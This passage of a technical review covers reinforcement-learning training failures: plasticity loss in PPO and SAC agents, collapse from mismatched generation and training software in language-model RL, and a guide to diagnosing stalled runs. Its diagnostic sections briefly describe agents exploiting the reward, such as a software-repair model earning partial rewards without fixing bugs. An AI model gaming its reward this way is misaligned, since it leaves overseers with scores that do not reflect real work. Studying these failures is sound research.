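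Bordne and Biedenkapp note that Hussing and colleagues instead attribute apparent primacy bias to early divergence of the critic, which has been trained on too few actions to estimate their values. Bordne and Biedenkapp's own experiments suggest that both primacy bias and critic divergence occur. They trained SAC, an actor-critic algorithm that stores experience, on three simulated robots with noisy observations or actions. Plasticity fell most early in training, but in the hardest noisy settings diverging value estimates were the main cause of failure.

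None of these measurements reliably diagnoses a loss of learning ability by itself. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) found that feature rank ordered the competing methods correctly on one image benchmark but not on another. In *PRIME*, the standard agent had a higher feature rank than the improved one, which the paper attributes to noise from dormant units. A variant that kept dormancy as low as the full method did still had an abrupt drop in return.

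### An ant on a slippery floor

The best-known demonstration in reinforcement learning is by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They used PPO to train a simulated four-legged ant to move forwards by controlling the torque at its eight joints. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor to a random value between 0.02 and 2, so the ant had to adapt its walk. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

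Standard PPO did well until the first change in friction and then got worse with almost every change. A new agent could learn to walk in 2 million steps, so the trained agent had become worse at learning the task, and the task itself had not become impossible.

The ant also failed when the friction never changed. Average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, its feature rank had dropped and its weights had kept growing. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to forgetting, and the lack of recovery to plasticity loss. They note that experiments on such robots typically stop at about 3 million steps, which would have hidden the collapse.

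Part of the trouble came from Adam, the optimiser that PPO normally uses. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Under the usual settings, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the first average and 0.001 in the second. Suppose the gradients have had a size of 1 and changing signs, so that the averages are near 0 and 1. A sudden gradient of 100 gives an update of

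$$\frac{0.1\cdot 100}{\sqrt{0.999 + 0.001\cdot 100^2}} \approx 3$$

times the learning rate. If the newest gradient has a weight of 0.01 in both averages, the update is only 0.1 times the learning rate. Dohare and colleagues made this change, and the ant did much better, but it still declined over successive changes in friction.

Two further additions largely kept the ant learning. *L2 regularisation* pulls every weight towards zero at each update. *Continual backpropagation*, the method Dohare and colleagues propose, replaces the least useful units. It scores each unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent updates. The lowest-scoring unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights are set to zero so that it doesn't affect the network's output until training changes them. New units are exempt from replacement for a while,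 since they would otherwise always score lowest. Replacements are rare. In one image classifier, the method replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates.

Dohare and colleagues found that L2 regularisation had to be strong to prevent the collapse, and that the simulated ant then got stuck with a mediocre policy. Continual backpropagation needed only a tenth as much L2 regularisation and performed better overall. Results were similar on two other simulated robots, Hopper and Walker, except that L2 regularisation alone did not fully prevent the decline on Walker.

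### How clipping fails when features collapse

The ant's policy collapsed even though PPO's clip is meant to prevent large changes in the policy. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, studied this kind of collapse on six Atari games and four simulated robots, training each robot with two types of unit. Feature rank declined in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot settings, and performance collapsed in three games and on three robots. More passes over each batch made the decline happen earlier by fitting the network more closely to temporary data.

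The clip works on one state at a time. It stops an update from a state once the chosen action's probability there has changed by 20 percent, but updates from other states can still change that probability further. This matters little when different states have distinct features, but when most units are dormant, an update for one state also changes the action probabilities in others.

Suppose only one feature is left, with a value of 1 in state $x$ and 2 in state $y$. There are two actions, and $d$ is the difference between their weights. The first action has the probabilities

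$$\pi(a_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad \pi(a_1 \mid y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2d}}.$$

The action's probability starts at 0.5 in both states, with $d = 0$, and its advantage is positive in both. The probability in state $y$ reaches the limit of 0.6 first, at $d = 0.20$, and state $y$ then stops contributing to the increase in $d$. State $x$ keeps raising $d$ until its own probability reaches 0.6, at $d = 0.41$. By then the probability in state $y$ is 0.69, an increase of 38 percent instead of the 20 percent set by the limit. When thousands of states share a few features, probabilities can exceed the limit by much more.

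Larger policy changes can damage the features further, which weakens the clip again. In the collapsed agents that Moalla and colleagues examined, all the units in the last hidden layer were dead, so the policy chose actions with the same nearly even probabilities in every state. Its entropy was already high, unlike in an exploration collapse, so an entropy bonus would not have helped. The networks had also lost much of their ability to fit arbitrary targets, which explains why they did not recover.

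Moalla and colleagues found the link between poor features and broken clipping only near the collapse, so it does not explain why the features deteriorated in the first place. Their remedy, *Proximal Feature Optimization*, penalises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big\|\phi_\theta(s_t) - \phi_{\text{old}}(s_t)\big\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ is the input to the last hidden layer's units and "old" refers to the policy that collected the batch. This limits changes inside the network as well as in the action probabilities. In the games Phoenix and NameThisGame, the penalty raised the feature rank, kept importance ratios closer to the clip's limits and prevented any collapse within the training budget.

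Sharing most layers between the policy and the critic also helped in those two games. It made things worse in Gravitar, where rewards are rare, because the critic's features collapsed and caused the policy's features to collapse too. Sharing also became harmful in Phoenix when Moalla and colleagues hid 90 percent of its rewards, so the difference between the games came from how rare the rewards were.

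### Which remedies work for PPO

Researchers developed many remedies for image classifiers or for agents that store experience, and these do not always work for PPO, which discards each batch after a few updates. Juliani and Ash tested them on a small maze game in which the agent collects blue jewels and avoids red ones. The agent trained for ten rounds, starting each with the weights from the previous round. Between rounds, the researchers rearranged the agent's input, replaced the 100 mazes with 100 new ones, or added 100 new mazes to the old ones.

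Agents that kept their weights did worse in later rounds than agents that started each round with new weights, both when the input was rearranged and when new mazes replaced old ones. The second result is surprising because the new mazes came from the same distribution as the old ones. When new mazes were added to the old ones, keeping the weights helped somewhat in training but hurt performance on unseen mazes.

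Replacing only the network's final layer did not solve the problem in any of the three conditions. Plasticity injection, which adds a fresh final layer without changing the current output, did worse than using no remedy in all three. CReLU units, which pass on negative inputs as well as positive ones, worked when the mazes changed but not when the input was rearranged.

The most consistent remedies kept pulling the weights back towards their starting distribution. *Regenerative regularisation* penalises the distance between each weight and its initial value. *Soft shrink and perturb* replaces the weights after every update with

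$$(1-\beta)\,\theta + \beta\,\theta_{\text{new}},$$

where $\theta_{\text{new}}$ is a fresh random draw. With $\beta = 10^{-6}$, the value Juliani and Ash used, a weight that training left alone would lose half its size in about 690,000 updates. Useful weights survive because the gradient restores them.

Layer normalisation eliminated the decline in training performance, but agents that used it sometimes did badly on unseen mazes. Combining it with soft shrink and perturb gave the best results overall. The ranking was similar in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent keeps discovering rooms that look different, both soft shrink and perturb and regenerative regularisation raised the score of an agent with a novelty bonus.

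Weight size and the number of dead units both predicted how much performance an agent lost. In a model of training performance that combined several measurements, the number of dead units did not improve predictions once the model included weight size. This suggests that dead units may partly result from weight growth, although a correlation can't establish that.

### Could a narrow bell curve explain the ant's collapse?

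The ant's policy is a bell curve whose spread $\sigma$ shrinks during training. Dohare and colleagues did not report this spread, and Grieco and colleagues argue that the omission changes how to read the results. They show that a small spread makes PPO's gradients large and prove that, under some conditions, sharpness grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. If the spread falls from 1 to 0.1, the largest stable learning rate falls to about 1 percent of what it was.

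In a test of this on a simulated robot arm, the spread was reset to its initial value every 500 iterations. The size of the gradient and the sharpness both changed quickly after each reset, and the sharpness followed roughly the predicted power. The rest of the network could hardly change in so short a time, so this is good evidence that the spread was responsible.

Grieco and colleagues then repeated the ant experiment with 100 random seeds and recorded the policy's spread. Under standard PPO, the spread collapsed along with the reward, but L2 regularisation kept it much larger, with or without continual backpropagation. Next, they trained standard PPO without regularisation and forced its spread to follow the schedule recorded from the L2 runs. The reward was about the same as with L2 regularisation, and the final policies' scores were equivalent when they acted without randomness.

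A penalty on weights can affect the spread because many programs store the spread as $\log\sigma$ and train it along with the weights. If the penalty also covers $\log\sigma$, it pulls $\log\sigma$ towards 0 and therefore $\sigma$ towards 1, which was also the starting value here. This could also explain why strongly regularised ants seemed unable to settle into good behaviour, since their actions stayed random.

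A second experiment let the spread shrink as it does in standard PPO but multiplied the learning rate by $\sigma^2$. The collapse disappeared, so oversized steps on a sharp surface were probably its immediate cause. But the reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the other methods. Grieco and colleagues conclude that a smaller learning rate doesn't restore the ability to adapt. The experiment doesn't show whether the ant adapted poorly because it tried too few different movements or because its learning rate had become tiny.

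The comparison also reversed an earlier ranking. Dohare and colleagues had found that continual backpropagation scored higher than L2 regularisation, but they scored the ants with randomness still in their actions. Without that randomness, continual backpropagation scored 20 percent lower than L2 regularisation.

Grieco and colleagues also tested adaptation by training agents to reach targets with a seven-joint arm, then locking its first joint and continuing training. Agents whose spread was reset to 1 solved the new task within 100 iterations, while those that kept their narrow spread did much worse, even with an entropy bonus. On the physical robot, the reset policy scored 0.045 on average over 50 targets, and the three others scored between −0.013 and −0.009. The physical test used only one trained policy per method, so it is better evidence that resetting helps on a real arm than of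 how much it helps.

These results show that the ant benchmark, as usually run, can't distinguish a network that has lost plasticity from a policy whose spread of actions has become too narrow. They don't rule out damage to the network. A narrow spread produces huge gradients, which may be what kills the units, and keeping the spread wide from the start would prevent that damage too. Testing whether a collapsed ant can still learn would require widening its spread after the collapse while leaving its weights alone.

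Grieco and colleagues write that the spread fully explains why the weight-based methods work, but they matched the schedule of only one such method. Their theory covers PPO with bell-curve policies. Atari agents choose among a fixed set of buttons, so they have no spread that could shrink, yet Moalla and colleagues saw their features collapse while entropy was high. Dohare and colleagues also found plasticity loss in image classifiers, which take no actions.

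### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does | Where it helped | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting the whole network | Makes all weights random again but keeps stored experience | SAC with noisy observations | A PPO agent would lose everything it had learned |
| L2 regularisation | Pulls weights towards zero | Ant with changing friction | Can hold the agent at a mediocre policy |
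| Regenerative regularisation | Pulls weights towards their initial values | Mazes, CoinRun, Montezuma's Revenge | Best strength differed a hundredfold between mazes and CoinRun |
| Continual backpropagation | Replaces the least useful units | Ant, Hopper and Walker | Scored below L2 on the ant without random actions |
| Equal averages in Adam | Limits sudden large updates | Ant with changing friction | Only delayed the decline |
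| Resetting the spread | Makes actions varied again | Arm with a locked joint | Applies only to policies with an adjustable spread |

Full resets suit agents that store a lot of experience, because the new network can relearn from it. Bordne and Biedenkapp reset SAC's networks every 200,000 steps, and the advantage over plain SAC grew as they added noise to the observations. Resets helped on the two harder robots but not on the easiest one. Without stored data, replacing a few units at a time preserves more of what the network has learned. Continual backpropagation does this, and in a long sequence of image tasks it reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, while a completely new network needed about 125.

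Klein and colleagues surveyed more than 50 remedies and concluded that general regularisation often works better than methods designed specifically to preserve plasticity. The evidence for normalisation is more mixed. It helped PPO over the ten rounds that Juliani and Ash tested, but when Dohare and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 800 tasks in a row, a different type of normalisation helped at first and did harm later. The shrinking learning rate that *SingularClip* describes could explain this. If so, normalisation also needs something to limit the weights. Combining remedies can also make results worse, as in SAC with noisy observations, where resets worked better alone than with layer normalisation.

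### Plasticity loss in language models

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for plasticity loss in eight language models with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and then started again with the first. From time to time, the researchers trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it learned.

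At first, practice with other languages made the larger models faster at learning Vietnamese. Eventually every model became slower. The number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline began was roughly

$$T = 1.3\times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.83},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters therefore delayed the decline by a factor of about 6.7. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. That is an extrapolation to more than three times the size of the largest model tested, and the changes in learning speed were small, typically a few percent or less.

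Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the eight languages were mixed evenly throughout, so plasticity loss does not require sudden changes of task. Some models developed larger weights, dormant units, or attention heads that attended too widely or too narrowly, but none of these consistently tracked the decline. The 12-million-parameter model, for example, kept getting worse at learning Vietnamese after its share of dormant units had stopped rising.

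In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning after *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions without using rewards. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes through the data. The longer training raised accuracy on MATH-500 only from 15.2 to 15.8 percent but cut entropy from 0.184 to 0.024. Reinforcement learning then improved the 32-pass model much less than the 2-pass model.

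The over-trained model had larger gradients during reinforcement learning, yet its weights moved less, possibly because the gradients kept changing direction and cancelled out in the optimiser's running average. Liu and colleagues restored much of the lost improvement by averaging the over-trained weights with those of the original model and then resetting the units most responsible for overconfident predictions.

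They call the problem plasticity loss, but an entropy of 0.024 also means that the model rarely tries a different solution. Its attempts at a problem would then often earn the same reward, leaving little to learn from even for a network that could still learn well. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could train the over-trained model on correct solutions to unfamiliar problems and compare its progress with that of the model fine-tuned for 2 passes.

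## Sudden collapse from oversized or mismatched updates

A run can improve for hundreds of updates and then lose most of its progress within a few. One update changes the policy too much, the changed policy collects worse data, and training on those data makes the policy even worse. Suppose a language model succeeds in 60 percent of its attempts at each problem, and a bad update cuts that to 2 percent. The share of eight-attempt groups that contain both right and wrong answers then falls from 98 to 15 percent, leaving little training signal to correct the mistake.

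Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that collapses under GRPO were often irreversible, even after they returned to an earlier checkpoint and retuned the clipping range. The damage had probably begun before the score fell.

### What PPO's clip leaves open

PPO's usual clip removes the incentive to raise a successful action's ratio above 1.2, but the ratio can still go higher.

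At the start of each batch every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect on the first step, however large that step is. If two actions are equally likely, an update that raises one logit by 2 increases that action's probability from 0.5 to 0.88, a ratio of 1.76. The clip then sets the action's gradient to zero, which doesn't reverse the change. Updates from other states can also change the probability, as happened in the networks whose features had collapsed.

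The clip also ignores actions that are missing from the batch. A standard measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}.$$

Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first is in the batch. If an update leaves the first at 0.5 but moves the others to 0.4999 and 0.0001, the only ratio in the batch is 1, yet the divergence is 1.78. The divergence grows without limit as the last probability approaches zero. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that PPO bounds neither the ratio nor the divergence. A lemma in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) implies that if every action's ratio stayed above 0.8, the divergence could not exceed $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$.

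Small changes also add up over a long answer. If each of 500 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, far inside the limit, the whole answer has become

$$1.01^{500} \approx 145$$

times as likely. If the ratios fall 1 percent below 1 as often as 1 percent above it, they mostly cancel, and the answer's probability typically changes by only about 25 percent. The danger comes from small changes in a consistent direction.

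### Two programs, one model

Large language-model systems usually generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split each token's importance ratio accordingly:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

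Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the generation program gave the token, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the training program gives it with the same weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is the token's probability under the current policy. The fraction $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu_{\text{old}}$ would be 1 if both programs computed the same probability. The fraction $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ measures *staleness*, the change in the policy since it produced the rollout.

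Long tasks increase staleness. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) points out that some coding episodes finish in minutes while others take hours or days. Waiting for the slowest would leave expensive hardware idle, so asynchronous systems keep training in the meantime, and one rollout may contain text from several versions of the model. Finished rollouts become even staler while they wait in a queue.

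The programs disagree because computers round their results and the two programs add numbers in different orders. Marek and Ryabinin note that in one 4-bit format, $(0.5+0.5)+2$ gives 3 but $0.5+(0.5+2)$ gives 2. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average disagreement in a 1.7-billion-parameter model was small, but the log-probabilities of a few tokens differed by nearly 1, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

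The same paper tested whether this matters by introducing VeXact, a generation program that matches the training program bit for bit. With ordinary generation software, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, the reward kept rising to 0.753. Only the generation software differed, so the mismatch caused the decline.

PPO's clip does not solve this problem. Many systems recompute the old probabilities with the training program, which sets every ratio to 1 at the first update, however different the generation program's probabilities were. Using the generation program's probabilities instead didn't prevent the decline either. In a test covering the first ten steps of training, 17.3 percent of tokens changed probability in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

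### How a small bias feeds itself

Marek and Ryabinin explain why rounding errors can do so much damage. Let $q$ be the generation program's policy, $R$ the reward and $s$ the gradient of a token's log-probability in the training program. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[Rs] = \mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \operatorname{Cov}_q(R,s).$$

The covariance is the learning signal. The other term, called *drift*, is zero when the training and generation programs' policies match. When they differ and rewards are positive, drift pulls the training policy towards the generation program's policy, regardless of which tokens earned the reward.

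Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and earns 1 either way. The generation program mistakenly adds 0.08 to the first token's logit, so it picks that token 52 percent of the time when the training program gives it 50 percent. Training then raises the token's probability towards 52 percent. The system copies the new weights to the generation program, which adds 0.08 again. With a step size of 1, the token reaches 90 percent after about 170 updates, although the reward never favoured it. Imitating a fixed model is safer because the learner can match it.

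Subtracting the group's average reward reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it, because the average advantage partway through a promising answer is still positive. *Score centering* subtracts $\mathbb{E}_q[s]$ from each token's gradient, which removes drift exactly. Marek and Ryabinin tested it on a 30-billion-parameter model with severe rounding in the generation program. It reached 30 percent training accuracy, compared with 12 percent for the best alternative and below 5 percent for every other method. With milder 8-bit rounding, even uncorrected training was stable over 800 steps and reached 58 percent. They exaggerated the mismatch to produce collapses in short runs, so the size of the benefit in ordinary training is less certain.

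Experiments with a smaller model showed that staleness and rounding need different remedies. PPO did not collapse when the generation program received new weights only every 64 steps, but it did when that program rounded to 8-bit integers.

### Why mixture-of-experts models are exposed

A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through a few of them. If the router scores two experts 0.301 and 0.300 and only one can run, a rounding error of 0.002 can change which one runs. Different weights then compute the token's probability, which may change a lot.

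Staleness has the same effect. Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that in a 48-layer model with 30 billion parameters, each update changed about 10 percent of the experts activated for the same rollout. Their earlier remedy was *Routing Replay*, which records the experts chosen for each token and reuses them during training.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested replay on another 30-billion-parameter model. Replay did not help with one update per batch. With two or four, training collapsed early if either replay or clipping was left out. At four and eight updates, replaying the generation program's choices worked better than replaying the training program's, which could not keep training stable. However, replay trains the model with experts that its router might no longer choose. *PR2* (2026) reduces this problem by predicting how the router's choices will change over the next few updates, and reports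 more stable training and better reasoning.

### One ratio for the whole answer

Zheng, Liu and colleagues proposed **GSPO**, or Group Sequence Policy Optimization, as an alternative to replay. It gives every token of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the same ratio,

$$\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. For the answer that became 145 times as likely, this ratio is 1.01. GSPO clips whole answers, and its upper limit in the published experiments was 1.0004. A 500-token answer reaches that limit when it has become 1.22 times as likely, so the limit on the whole answer is close to PPO's usual limit on a single token. A 5,000-token answer can become 7.4 times as likely.

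On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, GSPO trained stably without replay and outperformed GRPO with replay using the same compute, even though GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. In Verma's comparison, a model of the same type and size scored 4 percent with GRPO and 29.7 percent with GSPO.

The reason for GSPO's success is less clear. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the ratio as a weight but kept it for clipping, and the learning curves of a 30-billion-parameter model hardly changed. The benefit may therefore come from clipping whole answers. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) points out that a shared ratio makes the credit given to individual tokens less precise, and that GSPO's narrow clipping limits can slow learning.

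Zheng, Liu and colleagues call token-level ratios ill-posed, but Zheng, Lin and colleagues, from the same company, later defended them as an approximation. If each token's ratio is $1+\delta_t$, then

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t.$$

The probability ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, $\prod_t (1+\delta_t)$, which is close to $1+\sum_t \delta_t$ when the $\delta_t$ are small enough. For 500 tokens with $\delta_t = 0.0001$, both expressions are about 1.05. With $\delta_t = 0.01$, the product is about 145 and the sum gives 6. Token-level ratios are therefore adequate as long as the policy that generated the data is only slightly out of date and the sampling and training software compute nearly the same probabilities.

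### Correction weights and finer numbers

A *correction weight* multiplies a token's update by $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu_{\text{old}}$, so that tokens the generation program picks too often count for less. If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the generation program gave it 0.01, the weight is 20, and one rare token can dominate a batch. *Truncated* weights are capped at a limit, while *masked* weights discard samples whose weights exceed a limit.

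In Zheng, Lin and colleagues' runs with one update per batch, the model quickly collapsed without truncated weights. However, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports collapses even with them. Its experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that the model initially solved 20 to 80 percent of the time, so a good algorithm should approach 100 percent accuracy. In two software frameworks, GRPO peaked at 73 and 84 percent before collapsing. Truncated token weights only raised those peaks to 82 and 88 percent. Masked weights for whole answers prevented the collapse and reached 95 percent, but learning was slow because these weights vary so much.

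Switching from the usual number format, BF16, to FP16 worked better. Both use 16 bits, but the next number after 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16. The switch cut the mismatch over whole answers by a factor of about 24, and even a simple policy gradient with correction weights then reached about 99 percent. FP16 also improved training on a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Its drawback is a narrower range, with a maximum near 66,000, so training has to rescale small gradients to keep them from rounding to zero.

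Another advantage of higher precision is that it narrows the gap between the training and generation programs, while correction weights only adjust the update for it. Users receive answers from the generation program, so a model tuned for the training program may lose some accuracy when deployed.

Many developers nevertheless want less precise formats because they make generation faster. The evidence on whether this is safe is mixed. Marek and Ryabinin note that *FP8-RL* (2026) kept 8-bit generation stable with token-level weights alone, while Microsoft saw runs diverge even with 16-bit generation. Marek and Ryabinin suggest that drift takes longer to cause a collapse when the mismatch is mild, so short runs can look safer than they are. In the VeXact experiments, truncating token weights and rejecting badly mismatched answers brought results close to those of the run without any mismatch.

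### Do smaller steps solve the problem?

If oversized updates cause collapse, a lower learning rate might prevent it. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, tested this on Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They varied the learning rate and how many updates they made between copying weights to the generation program, and did not correct for staleness. The table shows the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models.

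| Updates between copies | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | Rate $2\times10^{-7}$ | Rate $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

In every collapsed run, the learning rate times the number of updates was $3.2\times10^{-5}$. With 32 updates between copies, a rate ten times lower delayed the collapse tenfold without preventing it. At a slightly lower rate, $8\times10^{-8}$, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed stable for about 1,400 updates. Smaller steps can therefore work, but the safe learning rate roughly halves each time the interval between copies doubles. The exact collapse times are uncertain because Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only when the system copied the weights, and most settings had a single run.

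An 8-billion-parameter model collapsed at the three higher learning rates and stayed stable at $10^{-7}$, but it learned more slowly at that rate. Copying weights more often would allow larger steps. Limiting staleness can help even when training doesn't collapse, since *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that admitting older rollouts slowed early learning. Its method for controlling staleness improved results on mathematics problems while keeping the time saved by asynchronous training.

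Smaller steps do not correct a persistent bias either. In the two-token example, halving the step size doubles the number of updates before the token reaches 90 percent, but does not prevent it. Smaller steps did help in *Beyond Precision* (2026), which reduces the learning rate only when average answer length surges, treating the surge as an early warning. This stabilised training and gave higher peak performance than a constant rate or standard correction weights.

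### A stable agent that did not learn

A stabilised run may still make no progress. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model to repair bugs in real software projects, using about 280 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench. The model issued commands in an isolated copy of each project, and at first received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise.

| Run | Main changes | Outcome |
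|---|---|---|
| SW1 | GRPO with no added safeguards | Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and outputs shrank to about four tokens |
| SW2 | Clip-Cov and a KL penalty | The run survived, with oscillations |
| SW3 | Stronger safeguards, different learning rate | Entropy was stable, but reward declined |
| SW4 | Different averaging of the loss, partial rewards | Reward was stable at first, then the model overfitted |
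| SW5 | More tasks, constant learning rate | Collapse at steps 18 to 22 |
| SW6 | Lower, decaying learning rate, stronger Clip-Cov, at most 10 turns | Stable to step 146 |

SW6 did not collapse, but its average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146. Only about 5 percent of attempts passed any test, and the highest scores came from the same tasks as before. SW6 changed several settings at once, although Verma describes the series as changing one thing per run. The run therefore doesn't show which change prevented another collapse.

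The partial rewards gave the model something to learn from when every repair failed. But they rewarded long outputs, running commands and editing files, so the model could get them without fixing the bug. Verma also argues that a model of this size succeeded too rarely at repairs across a whole project for reinforcement learning to build on. The runs can't separate these explanations, because none used a larger model or a reward that tracked progress on the repair.

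Verma proposes *on-policy distillation* as the next step. The model makes its own attempts and learns to match a stronger model's probabilities at every token, which provides a learning signal even when no attempt succeeds. Verma tried the method only on school-level mathematics problems, where the two models were already close and accuracy barely changed, so its value for software repair remains untested in this series.

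## Finding the cause of a stalled run

Verma's software-repair model trained stably for 146 steps without improving, and it was impossible to tell from its logs whether the model, the reward or the tasks had caused the stall. In most stalls, performance is flat and several explanations seem plausible at first. Engineers who train agents in simulation are more likely to find the right one because they can replay episodes, copy the agent and change one thing in the copy.

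It helps to check the environment first, then the agent's behaviour, then the training metrics. A fault in the environment distorts the rewards, and wrong rewards distort the advantages, which affect the entropy, the value estimates and most other numbers on a training dashboard. walkinglabs' *Reinforcement Learning Training Debug Guide* and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* both recommend roughly this order. Neither tests it against another, but checking the environment takes minutes, while a training run can take days.

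### Check the environment and the scoring

The first step is to measure how much reward three untrained policies earn: one that acts randomly, one that does nothing, and a script that makes a reasonable attempt at the task. A human player can replace the script if the controls allow it. walkinglabs suggests running the random and scripted policies for 100 episodes each, and advises against training until the script does clearly better than the random policy.

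If the script earns more on average than the trained agent, the agent has stalled. If idling earns more than a script that does the task well, the penalties outweigh the reward for success. A script that fails may be badly written, so it is worth watching the script run before blaming the environment. A random policy that never succeeds is only weak evidence of a problem, because success may be rare. The robot that needed 50 correct steps succeeded once in 194 attempts, and at that rate 100 attempts would have a 60 percent chance of containing no success.

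The script should use the same observations and send the same commands as the agent. A script that reads hidden simulator data shows only that the task is possible. For example, if the robot observes its joint angles but not their velocities, a forward tilt looks the same whether the robot is falling or recovering. If the two cases are equally common and need opposite actions, a policy that uses only the current angles can't be right more than half the time.

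One way to test for a missing variable is to train a second agent that also observes it. PyTorch suggests another check, which is to train a model to predict the next state and reward. Large errors may mean the observation leaves something out, but they also occur when the environment is random.

It helps to record both the actions the policy requests and the actions the simulator carries out, because they can differ. If the simulator limits every force to 1, requests for 3 and 5 both become 1. The policy's entropy can then look normal even though the robot makes the same movement every time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same warning about safety filters, which replace dangerous actions with safe ones and can turn many different requests into a single action.

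The program that scores a language model's answers can stall a run, so it is worth testing. Verma describes reward functions that return nothing after an error, which some training software counts as a reward of zero, and checkers that reject 1/2 because the answer key has 0.5. Either fault can make every reward zero, however good the model is. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which looks for errors in language-model agents, therefore gives every test task a reference solution and validates the task before the agent tries it. If the reference solution fails, the fault is in the task or the checker.

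### Watch episodes before reading the training measures

An average return doesn't show what the agent did. A return of zero might come from an agent that stands still or from one that earns 5 for progress and loses 5 in collisions. It helps to watch some of the best, worst and randomly chosen episodes from the latest checkpoint. The best episodes are the most likely to reveal that the agent is exploiting the reward, and the random ones show its typical behaviour.

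The next step is to plot each part of the reward separately, along with episode length and the reason each episode ended. PyTorch gives the example of an agent with an action for submitting its work. Early in training, submitting nearly always leads to failure, so the agent may learn never to submit. Its return would look like that of an agent that can't do the work, but nearly all its episodes would end at the time limit, and watching a few would show finished work it never submitted.

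### What the training measures suggest

Entropy, value estimates and importance ratios can now help narrow down the cause. Each pattern in the table has at least two explanations, so the last column gives a test that tells them apart.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Look-alike | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short episodes, steady return | The agent quits to avoid penalties | A faulty rule ends episodes too soon | Run the scripted policy and check why episodes end |
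| Full-length episodes, little reward for the task | The agent idles or collects a bonus | It can't perform the last part of the task | Plot reward components, then start near the goal |
| Falling entropy, flat reward | Exploration collapse | The agent has finished learning | Compare with the scripted score, then make actions more varied |
| Many zero-variance groups | Tasks are too hard or too easy | The attempts are nearly identical, or the checker is broken | Read the attempts and score a known correct answer |
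| Values above achievable returns | Overestimation or divergence | The critic lags behind a policy that got worse | Freeze the policy and see whether the gap closes |
| Many dormant units | Plasticity loss | The task doesn't need those units | Train the network and a new one on the same new targets |
| Importance ratios spike before a drop | The generation and training programs disagree | One update was too large | Compare the two programs' probabilities with identical weights |
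| Training reward rises, held-out score falls | The agent exploits the reward | Training and testing use different prompts or scoring | Score the same saved attempts both ways |

Exploration collapse and zero-variance groups are easy to confuse because either can cause the other's symptoms. Verma tells them apart by checking whether entropy is falling or every attempt in a group earns the same reward, but a model that has lost its variety shows both signs. Reading the attempts is more informative, because eight different wrong solutions suggest that the problem is too hard, while eight near-copies suggest that the model has stopped exploring.

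A critic's accuracy also needs more than one number. A common measure is the *explained variance*,

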